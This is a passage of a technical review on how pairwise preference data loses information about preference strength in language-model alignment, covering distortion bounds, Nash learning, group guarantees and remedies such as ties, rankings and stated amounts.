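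Small changes in the matrix can also change the mixture abruptly. If C beats A 51% of the time instead of 70%, the mixture is about 20% A, 2% B and 78% C. If C beats A 49% of the time, A becomes the Condorcet winner and gets all the weight, although its Borda score rises only from 0.695 to 0.705. An estimate from real comparisons could easily be off by two percentage points, so the learned policy might depend on chance.

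Choosing the von Neumann winner can also give strong preferences very little weight. Jamieson and colleagues imagine a contest between T-shirt designs in which one design beats every other 51% of the time. A second design loses to the first 51% of the time but beats all the rest every time. With ten designs, the first has a Borda score of 0.51 and the second 0.94. But the first is the Condorcet winner and therefore the von Neumann winner, so ideal self-play would always choose it. Jamieson and colleagues argue that the second design should win, and a Bradley-Terry model would rank it first if every pair were compared equally often.

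A fixed score is also the better target when cycles come from errors. If a model ranks Denver's population inconsistently, the solution is to supply the correct figure rather than train a policy that randomises between the model's mistakes. If cycles come from pooling people with different values, a developer can fit a separate score for each group, provided the data identify each person's group. In the example with accuracy, clarity and brevity, the developer can decide how much each criterion should count.

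## What is lost when the strength of a preference is not observed

Suppose two candidates attempt the same three tasks, and an examiner grades each attempt from 0 to 1:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| **B** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

A wins two of the three comparisons, but B has the higher average. This can't happen with pass-or-fail results, where every win has the same margin. Here the winning margin is 0.1 on task 1 and 1 on task 3, but a list of winners and losers doesn't show the difference.

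Distortion measures the resulting loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1. A method that counts wins picks A, so its distortion is 0.67/0.40, or 1.67. The distortion would rise to 50 if A's grades were 0.01, 0.01 and 0, and B's were 0, 0 and 1.

A better algorithm can't avoid the problem, as Whitfill and Slocum prove with two hypothetical developers who agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm gives them both the same model, which can be wrong for one of them. Training does involve trade-offs between prompts. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

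### Tasks as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, work out how large the loss can be. They treat a pretrained language model as a collection of strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step. Further training determines which strategy the model uses for each question. Comparisons would be enough if the model could distinguish all questions, because it could use the winning strategy on each one. But it has to treat many questions alike and use one strategy, or one random mixture of strategies, for all of them. This is like an election in which the questions are the voters and the strategies are the candidates.

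Suppose strategies A, B and C each come first on one of three questions, and strategy X comes second on all three. X is the best single choice for the three questions if second place is worth almost as much as first, and the worst if only first place is worth anything, but the pairwise comparisons are the same in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, some utilities make the distortion at least of order $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. This is true even if the algorithm can use unlimited error-free comparisons and choose them during training. The bound still holds when the utilities of all strategies on each question must add up to 1, which excludes extreme cases like the one with a distortion of 50.

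A simplified version of the proof with 100 strategies goes as follows:

1. Split the questions into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 comes first in group 1, strategy 2 in group 2, and so on up to strategy 10. The remaining strategies have the same order everywhere.
2. Let the algorithm choose a strategy, possibly at random. It must give at least one of the first ten strategies a probability of 10% or less. Suppose this is strategy 7.
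3. Now set the utilities. In group 7, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing. In the other groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

Always using strategy 7 would give an average utility of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$. The algorithm gets at most $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$, so its distortion is at least 5.7. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 51.

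The full proof also covers models that use different strategies for questions they can tell apart. It assigns questions to groups at random, so any set of questions that the model treats alike contains a similar mix of groups. This step requires far more questions than the model can distinguish.

The bound describes the worst case, in which someone chooses the utilities to defeat the algorithm. It rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that the typical loss is large. It is also hard to say how many strategies a real language model has in this sense.

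### Do raters penalise caution?

Zhao and colleagues expect losing information about preference strength to be especially harmful for reasoning. A model that often backtracks, stopping to check or redo a step, gives longer answers to easy questions but corrects some of its answers to hard ones. Like B in the first table, this strategy may lose most comparisons narrowly and win a few by a lot.

To test whether raters dislike backtracking, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer mathematics and reasoning questions ten times each. For each question, they looked for two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, played the part of a human rater. The table shows how often it preferred the answer without backtracking:

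| Answers compared | Instructions to the rater | Reasoning questions (LiveBench) | Mathematics questions (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest without backtracking, longest with it | Detailed | 52% | 78% |
| Shortest without backtracking, longest with it | Brief | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest of each kind | Detailed | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest of each kind | Brief | 70% | 78% |

In the first row, the rater preferred backtracking in 41% of the LiveBench pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a third model trained to reason before answering, also preferred direct answers, in 72% to 78% of pairs.

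The direction is consistent, but the samples were probably small. All the percentages match samples of 27 pairs from LiveBench and 18 from MATH, and 15 wins out of 27 could easily be chance. More importantly, both answers in every pair were correct, so the test leaves out cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one. A rater who recognised the right answer would prefer backtracking in those cases. The result shows that raters penalise unneeded caution, but not that preference training would suppress caution overall. The raters were also models from early 2025, and newer models or people may judge differently.

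In mathematics, a developer can avoid the problem by checking answers automatically. This is much harder for a research report or a travel plan, the kinds of task that mainly concern Zhao and colleagues.

### When people disagree

Strength also matters when the voters are people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and makes noisy choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model:

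$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they like better, and is not the $\beta$ that sets the penalty strength in DPO. If $\beta$ is 4.6, a person who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time.

Suppose 18.7% of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. With $\beta = 4.6$, the minority picks A over any other option 99% of the time and the majority picks the other option 61% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. Every other pair is also even, because each person values the two options equally.

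If each person makes only one comparison, either option in any pair is equally likely to win, so the learner can't identify A, even though A has an average utility of 0.187 and each of the others has 0.081. With many options, a learner that has to guess will almost always miss A, which gives a distortion of about 2.3.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the win rate away from 50% by only about four times as much (49 percentage points instead of 11). Weak preferences therefore count for too much in an average of votes. By adjusting the example, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method using one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

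$$\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12}$$

when there are many options. The numerator is the curve's slope at a gap of 0, and the denominator is its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1.

| How often people pick an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | $\beta$ | Best possible guarantee | Guarantee for reward-model training without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
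| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

More reliable choices make the worst case worse, because a weak preference then looks more like a strong one.

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival usually beats, achieves the best possible guarantee. The proof is short. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\beta(u - v)) - \tfrac12 \;\leq\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u - \left(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\right) v$$

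Let $u$ be a person's utility for the Nash policy's answer and $v$ their utility for the best policy's answer. The Nash policy wins at least half the time on average, so the left side averages at least zero. The right side must then also average at least zero, and rearranging gives the bound. The argument also works when both policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy.

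Reward-model training has a weaker guarantee, which also applies to DPO because both methods have the same ideal policy in this analysis. Without a KL limit, their worst-case distortion is at most the square of the Nash bound, and at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in $\beta$.

Suppose, for example, that 96% of people value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 4% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. With $\beta = 4.6$, A beats C 4.4% of the time and B beats C 4.9% of the time, so if nearly all comparisons involve C, the reward model ranks B above A. But A has an average utility of 0.19 and B has 0.04, and A beats B in 69% of direct comparisons. If the reference policy hardly ever produces C and the KL limit keeps it rare, the trained policy produces B instead of A, for a distortion of about 4.8. Nash learning would use the direct comparisons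 and favour A, although it needs enough of them to estimate the win rate.

This failure depends on C being common in the comparisons but rare in the reference policy's answers. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. For reward-model training with capped rewards, they find that distortion grows like $\beta B$ in a representative range of penalty strengths, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $B$ limits the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's share of the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. If the comparisons use the reference policy's own answers, distortion is of order $\beta$, which matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant. A developer can therefore avoid the worst distortion by choosing the comparison data carefully, without switching to Nash learning.

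The same concern applies to rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, fits a single Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with different tastes and tasks. Gölz and colleagues show that the top-ranked model could give users much less utility on average than another model. The site also compares new and highly ranked models more often, and for some uneven ways of choosing pairs, the worst-case distortion has no limit.

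### Guarantees for groups

A policy with high average utility may still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible guarantee to every group on a list at once. Each group's benchmark is the best single policy for that group. The groups may overlap, so the developer can't just train a separate policy for each one.

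The algorithm keeps a policy for every group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to. Each comparison a user makes updates the policies for all of their groups. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population, so small groups need more. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

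Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They also tested it on six answers to a question about why the sky is blue, which a language model had rated in the role of different readers. The learner saw one simulated comparison per person. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group:

| Method | Coffee | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
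| New method, with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| New method, without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained equal mixture of all options | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Using the groups clearly helped. But for coffee, serving the four coffees at random was better for the worst-served group than either method that ignored groups, because those methods raised the overall average by making some groups worse off. The simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher. The theoretical bound is infinite in that setting, so the method did far better than the theory guarantees. The researchers had chosen the groups partly for their different tastes, which probably favoured the method.

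### Can noise reveal strength?

The usual defence of comparisons is that people make more mistakes when two options are close, so the frequency of mistakes reveals how strong their preferences are. In the example with three graded tasks, suppose raters follow the logistic curve with $\beta = 4.6$. A beats B 61% of the time on each of the first two tasks, and B beats A 99% of the time on the third. B therefore wins 59% of comparisons overall, compared with 33% if raters made no mistakes. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each task gives gaps of 0.46, 0.46 and 4.6, which are proportional to the true gaps.

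With enough pairwise preference labels, a learner can find the best option. Most of the positive results are for this setting, including the claim that GINOP is as efficient as learning from rewards. They assume a known link function and a single scoring function whose scores are the utilities the developer wants to maximise.

Developers often discard this information. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many training pipelines collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority vote. A three-to-two vote is then recorded the same way as a unanimous one. In the example, the majority would prefer A on two tasks and B on one, so A would win again.

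Large gaps are also hard to measure even if the developer keeps every label, because raters almost never choose the worse option. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of an obvious spelling mistake and a dangerous medical error. Raters would reject both almost every time, so the two would appear equally serious from the choice frequencies. Most pairs in real datasets also have only one label.

Noise may also reflect how hard a difference is to see rather than how much it matters. Suppose a spelling mistake lowers the true reward by 0.1 and a medical error lowers it by 1, but the spelling mistake is easier to see. Raters choose the response without the spelling mistake in 99% of comparisons, and the one without the medical error in only 73%. The fitted reward gaps are 4.6 and 1.0, so the spelling mistake looks more than four times as important as the medical error when it is really a tenth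 as important. Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise is informative in their reasoning example for a similar reason.

They also show that data can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly without determining the utilities. Suppose an option's utility is its worth rather than its score, so that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i + u_j)$. On one task, A has a utility of 0.9 and B has 0.1. On another, A has 0.001 and B has 0.009. A wins 90% of the time on the first task and B wins 90% of the time on the second, so the fitted gaps are equal and opposite, and A and B appear to tie. But A's average utility is more than eight times B's. Comparisons within a task reveal only the ratio of the utilities, so multiplying both by 100 doesn't change the win probabilities. Zhao and colleagues prove that distortion in this model can grow in proportion to $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$, partly because the utilities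 on each task no longer have to add up to 1, so some tasks can matter far more than others.

The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. With unlimited comparisons, what a learner can find out depends on where the labels come from:

| Source of the comparisons | Can the learner find the option with the highest average utility? |
|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail results on the same tasks | Yes |
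| Error-free judgments of graded outcomes | Not always |
| Noisy judgments based on shared utilities, with a known link from utility gaps to win rates | Yes |
| Noisy judgments that depend only on utility ratios within each task | Not always |
| Many people with different utilities, one comparison each, known link | Not always |
| The same people, with many independent comparisons of every pair by each person | Yes |

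The last row also requires the same $\beta$ for everyone. Otherwise the learner can't distinguish a person with weak preferences from one who makes careless choices.

### Adding the missing information

The easiest remedy that Zhao and colleagues suggest is to tell raters to declare a tie unless one answer is much better. In the example with three graded tasks, the first two comparisons become ties and B wins. But ties discard small differences, which can add up. If A is better by 0.1 on 99 tasks and B is better by 0.5 on one, B wins the only comparison that isn't a tie, although A's total is 9.4 points higher. Ties therefore work best when outcomes fall into two clear classes, such as success and failure.

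Rankings of three or more options can help reveal disagreement between people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mixture of preferences among raters, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. The example in which every pair was even shows why. If people rank A with two other options according to the Plackett-Luce model, A comes first in 37.9% of rankings and last in 37.9%. If everyone considered A equal to the others, it would come first in a third of rankings and last in a third, so opinion about A must be divided.

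However, it's much harder to tell which side feels strongly. Suppose instead that 18.7% of people value A at 0 and everything else at 1, while the others value A at 0.1 and everything else at 0. Every pairwise comparison still splits evenly, but A now comes first in 36.0% of rankings and last in 36.0%. A is the worst option for this population, although it was the best for the original one. The learner could distinguish the two populations only by a difference of two percentage points, and only if the Plackett-Luce model is exactly right.

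Longer rankings also don't help if people make no mistakes, because the $\sqrt{m}$ bound holds even when the learner has a complete ranking of the strategies on every question. Gölz and colleagues find that their lower bound still applies to reward-model training and Nash learning when people compare several options at once, because these methods ignore which labels came from the same person.

A few absolute scores can help much more. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Amanatidis and colleagues, which reduces distortion from order $\sqrt{m}$ to a constant by asking each voter for a number of scores proportional to $\log^2 m$. So few are needed because the learner already has each voter's ranking. To find where utility drops below half of the top option's, it can ask about the middle of the ranking and then halve the remaining range each time, which takes about $\log_2 m$ questions.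 It can then do the same for a quarter, an eighth and so on. Ignoring constants, $\log_2^2 m$ is about 44 for 100 options and 400 for a million, so the saving over scoring every option is large only when there are very many options.

Whitfill and Slocum asked for the size of each difference instead. Five raters said how much they would pay to get the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. The researchers divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, then used a loss similar to DPO's to train the policy so that its gap between the two answers in each pair matched the scaled amount.

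In one experiment, raters also chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 92% of those. This is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information about trade-offs, though it covers only very small changes to a model.

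The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset. On new pairs, it chose the preferred answer about as often as one trained with DPO (51.6% versus 51.1%). It did better when the answers differed in substance (47.2% versus 44.8%) and worse when they differed in style (55.6% versus 66.7%). The method is meant to make this trade-off, but the gain on substance is small. The raters also paid nothing, so they had no financial reason to state the amounts accurately. Dividing by the standard deviation puts raters on a common scale, but it assumes that they all feel equally strongly on average.
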